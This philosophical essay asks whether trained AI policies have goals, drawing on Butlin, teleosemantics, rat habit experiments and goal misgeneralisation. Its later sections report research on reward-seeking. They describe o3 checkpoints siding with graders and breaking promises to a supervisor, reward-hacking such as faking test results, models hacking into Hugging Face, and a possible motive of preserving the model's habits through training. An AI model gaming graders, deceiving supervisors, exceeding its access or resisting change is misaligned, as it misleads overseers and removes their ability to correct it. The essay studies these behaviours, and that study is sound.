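Hearts have functions but no goals, so we need a further reason to infer that something with a function also has a goal. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that only some kinds of training provide such a reason.

He begins with Fred Dretske's theory of action. A bird learns to peck at red pellets because they taste good. It has an internal state that correlates with red pellets, and it learns to peck when in that state partly because of this correlation. For Dretske, this is enough to make the pecking an action.

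Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions would also make AlexNet an agent. AlexNet is a 2012 network that learned from labelled examples to sort images into 1,000 categories. It presumably developed an internal pattern that correlated with pictures of pandas, and training made that pattern produce the answer "panda" because of this correlation. So AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions, but it only labels pictures and doesn't seem to pursue anything.

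Butlin compares it with DQN, a system from 2015 that learned to play Atari games as well as people. DQN received the pixels on the screen and the change in the score, but not the correct button to press. Each action affected what it saw next, so a good move might earn no points at once but put it in a position to earn many later.

DQN deals with this by estimating Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and carries on from there. After each action, it moves its estimate in the direction of

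R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the action that looks best there, and γ is the discount factor. The first two terms are a new estimate that accounts for what just happened, and the last term is the old estimate. If the result is positive, the action turned out better than expected.

We can follow this in the corridor with the coin in cell 5 and γ = 0.9. All estimates start at 0, and for simplicity the agent corrects each one by the full amount.

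| | Step right from cell 3 | Step right from cell 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First run | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| Estimate after first run | 0 | 1 |
| Second run | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Estimate after second run | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first run, only the step that reaches the coin gets credit. On the second, some of that credit passes back to the step before it, which still earns nothing itself. Even if stepping left from cell 3 earned 0.5 immediately and ended the run, the agent would still learn to go right, because 0.9 is more than 0.5.

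In Butlin's terms, the step from cell 3 has instrumental value, and the agent learned to take it for that reason. He proposes that something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions. It must have learned to produce some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs. The learning must also have used information about how outputs affect later inputs, and must have had the function of increasing some kind of feedback over a whole episode. He holds that all agents, and only agents, have goals. AlexNet has the function of classifying images, but its answers never affected which image came next, so it couldn't have learned to give an answer for the sake of what would follow.

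The learner doesn't need to represent the consequences of its actions. Butlin accepts methods that play many games and average the total reward that followed each action. He excludes a program that works out the best route from a map its programmer supplied, because the program hasn't learned anything. A system that learns which of several slot machines pays best doesn't usually qualify either, because pulling a lever doesn't change the choices available next.

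The slot-machine verdict is harder to accept than the one about AlexNet. The mouse in the previous section made a single choice between left and right. If it had only ever learned to make that choice, it would apparently have no goal, but if we doubled the distance to the cheese so that it had to learn two steps, it could have one. It seems odd that whether the mouse wants cheese should depend on the number of steps it has to learn. Butlin says that people use "goal" in several ways, and that he isn't trying to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. He may be right that learning from delayed consequences is an important difference between systems, but it may not be what determines whether a system has a goal.

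### A copy with the same mapping

Once DQN has learned a game, we could record the action it takes in each state, then train a second network on these records by supervised learning until it took the same action as DQN for every input. Butlin says this copy would not be an agent, and so it would have no goal. If he is right, an input-output mapping can't identify a policy's goal, because two policies could have the same mapping even though only one has a goal.

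His reason is that the two training processes responded to different things. Suppose both networks step right from cell 3. The original learned to do this because it led to the coin, and the copy learned it because the label was "right". If every label had pointed away from the coin, the copy would have learned to walk away just as readily. The value of reaching the coin helps explain the labels, but played no part in the copy's learning. Butlin considers basing agency instead on what happens at the moment of choice, but thinks this would make it hard to distinguish AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much reasoning before it responds.

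Shea's discussion of imitation both supports and complicates this verdict. He says that if people pick up a behaviour just by watching others, with no feedback, their own learning hasn't stabilised it, but it may still have a function because of how it spread through their culture. Perhaps the copy's behaviour gets its purpose in a similar way. A heart has its function because it descends from hearts that helped their owners survive, even though it hasn't been through natural selection itself. Likewise, the copy's habit of stepping towards the coin descends from one that DQN acquired because it led to coins.

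Butlin could agree that the copy's behaviour has a purpose and still deny that the copy has a goal, on the grounds that a goal requires the right sort of learning. But if an engineer transferred DQN's weights to another computer, it would be strange to say that the second machine lacked a goal that the first one had, even though the second had never played a game. If the second machine can share DQN's history, we need a reason why the supervised copy can't. One possible reason is that the second machine has the structure that reinforcement produced, whereas the supervised copy may compute the same moves differently. That is a real difference, but it makes the case depend on what is inside the two networks as well as on how they learned.

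The verdict makes no difference to predicting behaviour while both networks stay fixed, because they would do the same thing in every possible situation. They might behave differently only if training continued. If someone moved the coin and let both networks learn from their original kinds of feedback, DQN could adapt to the new position by itself, while the copy would need new labels. But Butlin doesn't rely on this difference, since he counts a system as an agent even after its engineers have stopped it from learning.

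His verdict is therefore more convincing as a claim about why the copy acts as it does than as a reason to expect it to act differently. A simpler historical argument also counts against identifying goals by mappings. Suppose one agent earns a reward for reaching the coin, which is always in cell 5, and another earns a reward for reaching cell 5 while the coin moves around. Both might learn to always step right. Both learned from delayed rewards, so both have goals by Butlin's standard, and if the rewards determine the goals, those goals are different. This argument depends on rewards determining goals, but not on whether a supervised copy can have a goal.

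### From predicting text to earning rewards

Large language models begin in much the same way as the supervised copy. In pre-training, a model receives a piece of text and predicts the next word, and the training process then adjusts its weights according to the actual next word. Butlin concludes that models with only this training, such as GPT-3, aren't agents. Their predictions never affected what text came next in training, so they couldn't learn to choose one word for the sake of later ones. When people use such a model, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but this happens after training and so doesn't affect what the model has learned.

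Pre-trained language models are copies of human writers, roughly as the second network is a copy of DQN. Their case makes it less plausible that copying always passes on a purpose, because they have learned from letters by both buyers and sellers, and it is hard to believe that they want both a low price and a high one. The second network copied only DQN, so its case is clearer.

Most models that people use have had further training. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) takes training history to determine what counts as success for a language model, and describes how this further training works. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and their judgements are used to train a second network that scores new answers in place of human reviewers. If the score comes at the end of an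 answer, training can credit an early word for the later words it makes possible. This seems to be the sensitivity to later value that Butlin requires.

He mentions a model of this kind, InstructGPT, without saying whether it is an agent. In the abstract of a later paper, *The agency in language agents*, he writes that it isn't obvious that systems built on language models are agents. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a lecture slide deck, summarises his conclusions. He counts chatbots with reinforcement training as agents, with the reservation that the training covers one prompt at a time and not a whole conversation. He considers chatbots without reinforcement training borderline, because it is unclear how systematically they can learn from the text they are given.

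Given this reservation, a model that learned only from scores for single answers might have the goal of giving answers that people rate highly, but no goal for how a conversation should end. But suppose a model learned by writing code, running it, reading the error messages and trying again, with a reward only when the code worked. Its outputs would have changed its later inputs throughout training, so it would meet Butlin's conditions about as clearly as DQN does. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) goes further and says that we may reasonably describe systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead as acting for reasons.

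It is less clear how much of a model's behaviour reinforcement can explain, because so many of its abilities come from pre-training. *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* tentatively favours the view that reinforcement organises these abilities into the pursuit of goals. The historical account can allow for this, because a thing's function can change. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) gives the example of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when children started playing with it. Similarly, a model might learn to explain things clearly because doing so helps it predict textbooks, and keep that ability because clear explanations earn rewards.

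Butlin says a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of its outputs. A model with a little reinforcement training might therefore pursue a goal in some of its outputs and merely continue the text in others. If so, the model may have no single goal that covers all its behaviour.

### Purposes without a history

We often don't know how a thing came to exist, and some philosophers think we don't need to know this to identify its function. Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. A heart contributes to circulation by pumping blood, whatever its history. But its sound also helps doctors diagnose disease, so the function we identify depends on which capacity we choose to explain. The proposal also doesn't clearly explain how a part can fail to perform its function, since a heart that stops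 pumping no longer makes that contribution.

Piccinini tries to avoid both problems in a blog post, *Teleological Functions*. In an account he developed with Corey Maley and Garson, functions are regular contributions to the goals of organisms. This covers both hearts and tools, and a part malfunctions if it doesn't contribute as it should. He admits that Elselijn Kingma found a flaw in an earlier version. A stomach may stop digesting because its owner is running hard or because poison has paralysed it. It contributes equally little in both cases, but only the second is a malfunction. Piccinini's solution is that only the runner's body is making a trade-off, by diverting blood from the stomach to the muscles.

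This account works well for a robot that fetches coins for its owner. The robot contributes to the owner's goals, and it malfunctions if it brings back nothing. But the account explains functions in terms of goals, so it can't also explain what makes something a goal. The only goals in the example are the owner's, and we wanted to know about the robot's.

Another way to do without training history is to appeal to what people use a system for. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes that an AI system has the "deployment function" of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. On this view, if a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is its function, even if it learned only to predict words.

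Nobody designed the parts of a trained network one by one. Hurshman argued in 2024 that these parts therefore can't get functions from engineers' intentions, because the engineers don't know what the parts do. The abstract's counterexample is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals contribute to that by forming the plates. In the same way, a group of artificial neurons could be for detecting coins if detecting them is how it helps an agent fetch them, even if nobody has noticed.

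The abstract also argues that deployment functions suit people who study the insides of AI systems. They usually want to know how a part helps with the tasks we now use the system for, and care less about what training rewarded. That seems right when they are looking for faults in a system with a settled use, but deployment functions are less helpful for working out a policy's own goal. If we deploy both corridor policies to fetch coins, they have the same deployment function, and we still can't tell which will fail when the coin moves. A policy can also gain a new deployment function without any change to its weights. If a teacher uses a chatbot for tutoring and a criminal uses it to write scams, it has both functions. Training history is often what we need to predict failures. Someone who knows that the coin was always on the right in training has a good reason to test the agent with the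 coin on the left.

### Swampman and the lucky policy

Demski (2025), in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, distinguishes two senses in which something can be optimised for an end. It is historically optimised if a past process, such as evolution or training, shaped it for that end. It is structurally optimised if we can predict it well by supposing that it serves the end, as we can predict a chess grandmaster's moves by supposing that she wants to win. Demski is writing about what gives thoughts their meaning, but the distinction applies equally to goals. The goal-directedness score in the previous section, for example, measures something close to structural optimisation.

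Philosophers test such accounts with an imaginary creature called Swampman, who forms by chance from particles in a swamp and is an exact duplicate of a living adult. He walks, talks and reaches for food as the original would, but has no past. The accounts lead to different conclusions about him.

| Account | When Swampman first forms | After he has lived for a while |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection alone | No functions | Still none |
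| Shea's stabilised functions | No functions | Gains them as he survives and learns |
| Butlin's account of goals | No goals | Gains them as he learns |
| Cummins's causal contributions | Has functions | Has functions |
| Structural optimisation | Has purposes | Has purposes |

The goal-contribution account isn't in the table because its verdict depends on whether Swampman already has goals to which his organs can contribute.

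Shea makes the historical verdict easier to accept by imagining two swamp monkeys. One grasps any grape it sees, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of the grape. Shea argues that when the monkeys first form, nothing makes one way of reaching correct and the other a mistake, even though the second monkey seems to keep missing. Once the first monkey's reaching has fed it and feedback has reinforced the habit, its reaching can succeed or fail. Shea doesn't define functions by future benefits, which would give Swampman functions immediately, because almost any output would be useful in some circumstances and a benefit that hasn't happened yet can't explain what a creature does now.

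Structural optimisation avoids this odd delay but has its own problem. Demski suggests that drifting gas somewhere in the universe must at some moment form the shape "1+1=2". If only present structure matters, the gas seems to mean something. James Diacoumis replies that the gas has no mechanism for producing messages, while Swampman has mechanisms that produce thoughts and others that use them. Defenders of the historical view can answer, as David Papineau does, that their theory needs to fit only the actual world. We don't give up the claim that water is H₂O just because we can imagine something else that behaves like water.

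With a small enough policy, this kind of luck isn't far-fetched. The corridor agent has three possible moves in each of twenty situations, which makes 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, deterministic policies. Exactly one of them always steps towards the coin. If an engineer generated random policies and kept one because it collected every coin, her search would be a kind of selection, and the policy would have a purpose on most historical accounts. If the first random policy happened to be the right one and she installed it untested, it would have no history of success to give it a purpose. She might have meant it to fetch coins, but that purpose would come from her and not from training. Swampman would soon acquire a purpose by learning, but this policy would not, because its rule never changes.

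The two policies would collect exactly the same coins, so judging their purposes by their histories doesn't help us predict what they will do. A large network would almost certainly never arise by such luck, and how a trained network learned is often good evidence of how it will act. But history and structure can also support different conclusions about the goal of an ordinary trained policy, such as the one that always steps right. Its history suggests that its goal is the coin, but once the coin moves, we can predict the policy better by supposing that it is heading for the wall.

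## Which purpose does a policy have when several fit its training?

Whenever the corridor agent earned its reward, it touched the coin and reached the right-hand end in the same step. If a purpose is a selected effect, we need to know which of these effects training selected, but the training record doesn't obviously settle this. Philosophers have argued about the same difficulty since the 1980s, often using frogs as the example.

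### Flies, food and small dark things

A frog darts out its tongue at anything suitably small, dark and moving, which in a pond is usually a fly it can eat. In 1990 Jerry Fodor asked what the frog's detection mechanism is for detecting. Suppose that, where the frog lives, all flies are small, dark and moving, and nothing else is. Snapping at flies is then as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so it seems that natural selection can't have favoured one over the other. Yet the answer to Fodor's question determines what counts as a mistake. If the frog snaps at a passing lead pellet, the mechanism has malfunctioned if it is for detecting flies, but not if it is for detecting small, dark, moving things.

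We can sometimes break such a tie by asking which property the selection depended on. Elliott Sober's *The Nature of Selection* (1984) describes a toy with balls of several sizes and a series of sieves. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these all happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, since a small red ball would also have got through. The program that rewarded the corridor agent checked whether the agent was in the coin's cell, not whether it was in cell 5. So in Sober's sense, training selected stepping right because it reached the coin.

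This doesn't help when several effects form a chain and each one makes a difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary population of antelopes in which a new form of haemoglobin spreads. It takes up more oxygen, so the antelopes can live on higher ground, where they find richer summer pasture. They become healthier and have more offspring. Natural selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects. The frog's snapping has a similar chain of effects, from hitting a small dark thing to getting food to surviving.

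Ruth Millikan's answer depends on how the frog uses the signal from its eyes. The signal goes to the mechanism that catches prey, whose function is to feed the frog. She asks what had to be true on past occasions for the signal to help that mechanism feed the frog. There had to be food in front of the frog, so the signal means that food is there. Critics reply that, by this reasoning, the signal would have to mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby", since neither an infected fly nor a healthy fly with a crow beside it would have helped the frog. Millikan disagrees because the frog's eyes pick up nothing that carries information about infections or crows.

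Karen Neander argues that what a frog's visual signal means depends on what its eyes can respond to. Natural selection could favour only responses that frogs' eyes were capable of, and no frog's eye has ever responded to nutritional value. On her account, the signal means that something small, dark and moving is there, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen correctly even though it gets no food. Frogs can still make mistakes. After damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, they try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

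Paul Pietroski sharpens the disagreement with an invented case. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs when they see red. They enjoy this state, so they climb the nearest hill each morning to see the sunrise. The climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Millikan accepts that on her theory the brain state means something like "fewer snorf this way". But if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, these kimu would eagerly approach it.

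We explain why kimu climb hills by referring to the snorf, and predict where a kimu will go next by referring to the colour red. Millikan's answer is better suited to the explanation and Neander's to the prediction, so it is less surprising that philosophers have not settled on either. Other philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, see no harm in leaving the frog's case indeterminate. In 2021, Bergman compared this indeterminacy to ordinary vagueness and suggested that it could explain why philosophers still disagree about the frog.

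### What training rewards all at once

The frog debate is about what a signal represents, but David Papineau has a similar theory of desires, in which the content of a desire is the effect for which evolution or learning favoured it. His critics point out that a desire for food leads to movements, then to eating, then to absorbing nutrients and finally to greater fitness, and that past selection favoured it for producing all of these. Papineau tries to pick out one of them with a rule about which effect is most immediate at the right level of description, but the rule is controversial.

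Suppose a language model learns to write code, and its designers want code that works. A program called the grader scores each answer by running some tests on it, and the training algorithm reinforces answers with high scores. The candidates for the model's purpose include the intended task (working code), the reward (a high score) and anything that reliably accompanied them, such as passing the tests the model could see.

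Training selects answers by their scores, so the fact that every reinforced answer scored highly is weak evidence that the model is trying to get high scores. Suppose that 1,000 answers earned a high score, and 20 of them contained faults that the tests missed. All 1,000 reinforced answers then had a high score, but only 980 had working code. If this difference favoured high scores over working code as the model's purpose, the same reasoning would favour reproduction over food as the purpose of the frog's snapping, since a meal counted for natural selection only if the frog went on to breed.

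Millikan's and Neander's questions also have different answers in the corridor. Millikan's question is what had to be true for stepping right to earn a reward, and for both policies the answer is that the coin was on the right. Neander's question is what the policy was responding to, and here the policies differ. The coin's position caused the coin-seeker to step right, even though that position never varied in training. It had no influence on the policy that always steps right, so training can't have reinforced a response to it. Neander's question therefore separates two policies that earned the same rewards in the same corridor, but answering it requires a fact about the policies that the record of rewards doesn't contain.

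### Rats and spoiled food

Animal psychologists found a way to test for such facts long before anyone trained a large network. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it wants the food and expects to get it, or because the sight of the lever triggers a movement that was rewarded before. We can't tell which by watching the rat press while the food is still good.

In *Instrumental responding following reinforcer devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) gave rats two kinds of pellet, one for pressing a lever and the other for free. They then made some rats ill after eating the earned pellets, and others ill after eating the free ones, until the rats refused to eat the kind that had preceded their illness. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again, but without giving them any pellets. Rats that had learned to dislike the earned pellets pressed less than those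 that had learned to dislike the free ones.

The final test had to be run without food, because if pressing had still produced the unpleasant pellets, even a rat that pressed automatically could have learned to stop. With no food, the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing brings these pellets and that the pellets are bad. Illness alone can't explain the result, because both groups had been ill.

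In *Variations in the sensitivity of instrumental responding to reinforcer devaluation*, Adams (1982) then varied the amount of practice. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less once they had been put off the food. Rats that had made 500 kept pressing even though they would no longer eat the food, which psychologists call a habit. But De Wit and colleagues (2018) tried to produce this effect of extra practice in people in five experiments and failed each time.

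This is awkward for anyone who infers an animal's goal directly from its history. Food reinforced all 500 of the well-practised rats' presses, so the selected-effects account supports saying that they press for food at least as strongly as it does for the other rats. Yet the well-practised rats keep pressing when they no longer want the food. The purpose of their pressing may still be to get food, just as the purpose of a heart is to pump blood, but we would predict their behaviour badly if we assumed they were trying to get food.

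DQN, the Atari-playing system from the previous section, would resemble the well-practised rats. Suppose it has learned to fetch the coin in the corridor, and we then make the coin deduct a point and test DQN without further training. Its estimates of each step's value stay the same, so it walks straight to the coin. A program that planned its route from a map and an up-to-date list of rewards would stay away. Butlin's standard gives the opposite ranking, since he counts DQN as having goals but says that a planner that has learned nothing has none. People use "goal" both for behaviour that depends on the current value of its outcome, which the rat experiments test for, and for behaviour that past outcomes have shaped, which is Butlin's standard.

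### Moved coins and mixed-up features

Researchers usually test networks by changing their surroundings, since a network has no appetite that they could reduce. In the CoinRun experiment, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin and the agents ran past it. This is the standard example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy remains competent in new circumstances but pursues something its designers didn't intend. The result is evidence that the agents weren't pursuing the coin, but they might have been heading for the end of the level, or just moving right wherever nothing blocked the way.

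When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in as few as 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often. A few such levels can therefore greatly affect which candidate purpose an agent learns to pursue.

Another of their experiments involved a chain of means and ends, like the antelopes' haemoglobin. Agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, so it always made sense to pick one up. The test had more keys than chests, and the agents kept collecting keys they didn't need. Training seems to have made them pursue keys for their own sake, though they may also have failed to work out how many they needed.

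Brown and Young tested cases where the candidate purposes involve different features of the same object. An agent that has learned to reach a red cross, for example, has never had to choose between red things and crosses. When they gave their agents such choices, shape usually mattered more than colour. The cross was the most influential feature and black the least. The reward had not favoured shape over colour, but earlier research had found a similar bias towards shape in image-processing networks of this type.

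The order of training also mattered. Some early preferences lasted through the second stage even though they were for features that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value it more and learned to care less about the second goal's new features. For example, an agent that learned to reach red crosses and then black crosses would already be drawn to crosses, so it would have little need to learn about black. Brown and Young found that reversing the two stages could change an agent's final preferences significantly. Two agents might therefore end up pursuing different things even if a list of the effects that training rewarded were the same for both.

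### Whose side is the model on?

Much recent research on language models concerns the possibility that a model pursues the reward itself. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this behavior, called reward-seeking, from the more familiar problem of reward-hacking. Reward-hacking means earning a high reward by doing something the designers didn't intend. A boat in a racing game did this by spinning in circles, although it had no concept of a reward. Reward-seeking means working out what would earn a high reward and acting accordingly. For example, a reward-seeking model might consider faking its test results, conclude that a grader would notice, and write honest code instead. Its designers would get the code they wanted, but they couldn't tell from the code that the model had written it for the reward.

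To separate the reasons, Meinke and his colleagues studied copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They wanted to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes too. Putting the new information in the prompt wasn't reliable, because models often recognised the test. In one case a model sided with users on the grounds that graders would reward it for doing so.

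The researchers trained the models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. Some described a grader that gave higher scores to Python code with list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list, while users preferred ordinary loops. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. The documents never showed an AI system acting on these preferences, because the model could then have imitated that behavior without aiming to satisfy anyone's preferences.

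It was necessary to set the grader against someone else. In early trials, the researchers told models about the preferences of only one party. They had trained one of these models to please OpenAI's leadership. After training on documents saying that EU law favoured comprehensions, it reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote comprehensions. With two opposed parties, the model can't please both. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, Højmark and colleagues define the result as

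grader gap = rate(grader wants f, other party doesn't) − rate(other party wants f, grader doesn't),

where f is a feature such as using comprehensions, and each rate is how often the model's output has that feature. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and a larger positive gap means that it sides more with the grader.

The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. They also checked it on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. For a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the gap from 33 to 86 percentage points.

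In the o3 run, the average gap in favour of the grader across 14 sets of coding tasks tended to grow from earlier to later stages. The gap between other pairs of parties, such as users and EU law, changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

A further test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but its task then turned out to require the tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

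| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The odds that the late model would break its promise were about 68 times as high when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task as when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early model, they were about twice as high. The late model had already been breaking its promise at roughly the 87% rate before it learned from any of the documents, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the early model, which leads Højmark and colleagues to suspect that both also made honesty more prominent in general.

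These results make it hard to argue that the late model aimed only to finish its tasks, or that it valued honesty for its own sake. However, they come from one training run. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project and may have missed a small effect, but it still counts against Meinke's remark that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking.

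### More candidates behind the reward

Even a large grader gap does not show what the model's final goal is. A model might want high scores for their own sake, or because low scores would lead its developers to change it. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking, since both make behaviour depend on what the grader rewards. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that wanting a high reward in the current episode is only one of several similar motivations, and that some of the others are at least as plausible. For example, a model might care about whether training will preserve its present habits, and treat reward only as a means to that.

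Some of the people who examined o3's reasoning reached a similar view. In a discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one of them recalled that others had often described the model as just seeking reward in each episode, but thought the correct interpretation was "we can't tell what it is". Further tests might separate some of these motivations, for instance by convincing a model that its scores no longer affect its training. But a model that suspected it was being tested could behave as it thought the testers wanted, which is why Højmark and colleagues used documents.

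The same caution applies to evidence from accidents. Meinke mentions that models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Training surely hadn't rewarded that particular action, he argues, so the models must have derived it from the pursuit of high reward. This is a good argument against a narrow habit, because a habit wouldn't produce a break-in that had never happened before. It is a weaker argument for reward in particular, since a model determined to complete its task by any means might have done the same.

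### Does varied training help?

Training in more varied circumstances can rule out some unintended goals. In CoinRun, moving the coin away from the wall separates the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the wall. Varying the tasks can't separate the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of getting reward in the same way, because we can't reinforce a policy for reaching the coin when it gets no reward.

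Varied training may even make reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a model's traits more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking.

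Arithmetic makes the prediction plausible. Suppose training consists of 1,000 successful episodes, divided equally among 10 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind can be reinforced at most 100 times, while a general strategy such as "work out what the grader wants" could be reinforced up to 1,000 times. If we divide the same episodes equally among 100 kinds of task, the limit for each narrow habit falls to 10, but the limit for the general strategy is still 1,000.

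A general strategy also has to occur before training can reinforce it. *Physics of RL* explores this with a separate toy model, in which reward-seeking may start out very rare but can still win if training is varied enough. The boundary between winning and losing is roughly a straight line when initial rarity and training variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales. So if making reward-seeking ten times rarer at the start meant that it needed three times as much variety to win, making it a hundred times rarer would mean that it needed about nine times as much.

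The same arithmetic applies to any general strategy, including "do what the user intends". Variety helps reward-seeking more than it helps this strategy only if graders sometimes reward what users don't intend, or if the model can work out what the grader rewards more easily than what the user intends. The growing gap in the o3 run is consistent with the prediction but doesn't test it, since Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one run rather than runs with different amounts of variety.

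### Examples and reasons

Developers can also change what they teach. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared several kinds of training on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. One test put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could misbehave. Training it directly on similar dilemmas improved its score on that test, but not its results on separate audits of its behaviour.

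The researchers also tried training that looked much less like the test. After they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in the test's fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why.

The difference can be explained by which purposes each kind of training leaves open. If a model learns from cases like those in the test, "behave well in stories of this kind" fits its training as well as "behave well" does. A model that has only learned to give advice can't have picked up a habit tied to those stories, so if it behaves well in them, it must have learned something broader. That might be an understanding of the reasons or a better idea of what Anthropic approves of. To tell these apart,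 we would need something like the contrastive documents, with a grader that rewards the opposite of what the reasons support.

### What do the tests reveal?

Each of these experiments shows what an animal or a policy does now, in circumstances that its training didn't cover. That doesn't necessarily reveal the purpose that training selected, because the same training can produce different policies, as Shah and colleagues pointed out. Suppose two networks are rewarded for reaching the same coin, and one learns to seek the coin while the other learns to always step right. When we move the coin, they behave differently. But if the reward fixes the purpose, both networks have the same purpose.

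A defender of selected purposes could reply that this describes the history too coarsely. Training reinforced whatever was producing the behaviour at the time, and in one network that included a response to the coin. On this view, which follows Neander, moving the coin does provide evidence about history, because it shows what the policy is sensitive to now and was probably sensitive to when training reinforced it. The inference is uncertain because sensitivity can change during training, as it did in the well-practised rats, which were sensitive to the value of food earlier in training but not by the end.

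With a network, we can check this by testing copies saved during training, as Højmark and colleagues did. If learning that the grader rewards honesty changes a late copy's behaviour much more than an early copy's, that is some evidence that sensitivity to the grader grew while training was rewarding it. We can't observe selection this directly in frogs. But the researchers had to train each copy on about 20 million tokens (pieces of text) of invented documents before testing it, so they measured an altered model. They would also need to compare runs with different rewards to show that the reward caused the increase.

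This reply also takes away much of the appeal of a historical account, which was that we could find a policy's purpose by looking at the reward and the training environment. If the purpose depends on what the policy was responding to, we have to study the policy itself. For predicting what the policy will do, it then makes little difference whether we call what we find its selected purpose or its present disposition. The distinction still matters for judging failure. When the coin moves and the agent runs into the wall, we can call this a malfunction only if stepping right was for reaching the coin, because a policy whose purpose was to reach the wall has succeeded.

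### Different goals in different contexts

A policy may also have no single goal for a test to find. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs, not of the model as a whole. They suggest that in ordinary conversation a model might follow rules of thumb about what satisfies users, but that it might reason about graders in tasks that resemble its reinforcement training.

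Something similar happens in rats. In *Renewal of goal direction with a context change after habit learning*, Steinfeld and Bouton (2021) gave rats a moderate amount of practice at pressing a lever that delivered food in one chamber, and much more practice in another. They then made the food aversive. The rats pressed less in the chamber where they had practised moderately, but kept pressing out of habit in the other. Whether these rats pressed the lever to get food therefore depended on which chamber they were in.

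Varied behaviour doesn't show that a policy has several goals. The late o3 model mostly kept its promise under one set of documents and mostly broke it under the other. A single goal, doing what the grader rewards, accounts for most of both results, though we could also describe the model as valuing honesty in one situation and success in the other. To find out whether a policy pursues different things in conversation and in coding, we would have to change its beliefs about the grader in each setting and see whether both kinds of behaviour shift.

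If only the coding behaviour shifted, we could still describe the policy as having a single goal, such as "satisfy the user in conversation and the grader when coding". But we can always write such a goal by listing what the policy does in each context, just as we can always write a reward function that rewards a policy for copying itself. The combined goal would be more than a list if we could use it to correctly predict what the policy does in an unlisted case, such as a conversation in which the user casually asks for a few lines of code. If we couldn't, we would lose nothing by saying that the policy has two goals. Two policies could then have the same goal in conversation and different goals when they write code, and there would be no further fact about whether their goals are the same overall.

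## Do goals depend on what happens inside the policy?

Researchers can test a policy from the outside by moving a coin or changing what a model believes about its grader. They can also look inside a trained network and read every number in it. It is disputed whether they could learn anything about a policy's goal this way that they couldn't learn from its complete behaviour.

### The case for behaviour

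Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, has argued that goal-directedness depends only on behaviour. People mainly want the concept to predict whether a system will be safe and perform well enough to compete with other systems. Safety and performance depend only on what the system does, so Shimi concluded that goal-directedness should too. Otherwise, two systems could act identically in every situation, and so be equally safe, yet differ in goal-directedness. The same reasoning applies to which goal a system has, so if it is right, two policies with the same input-output mapping can't have different goals.

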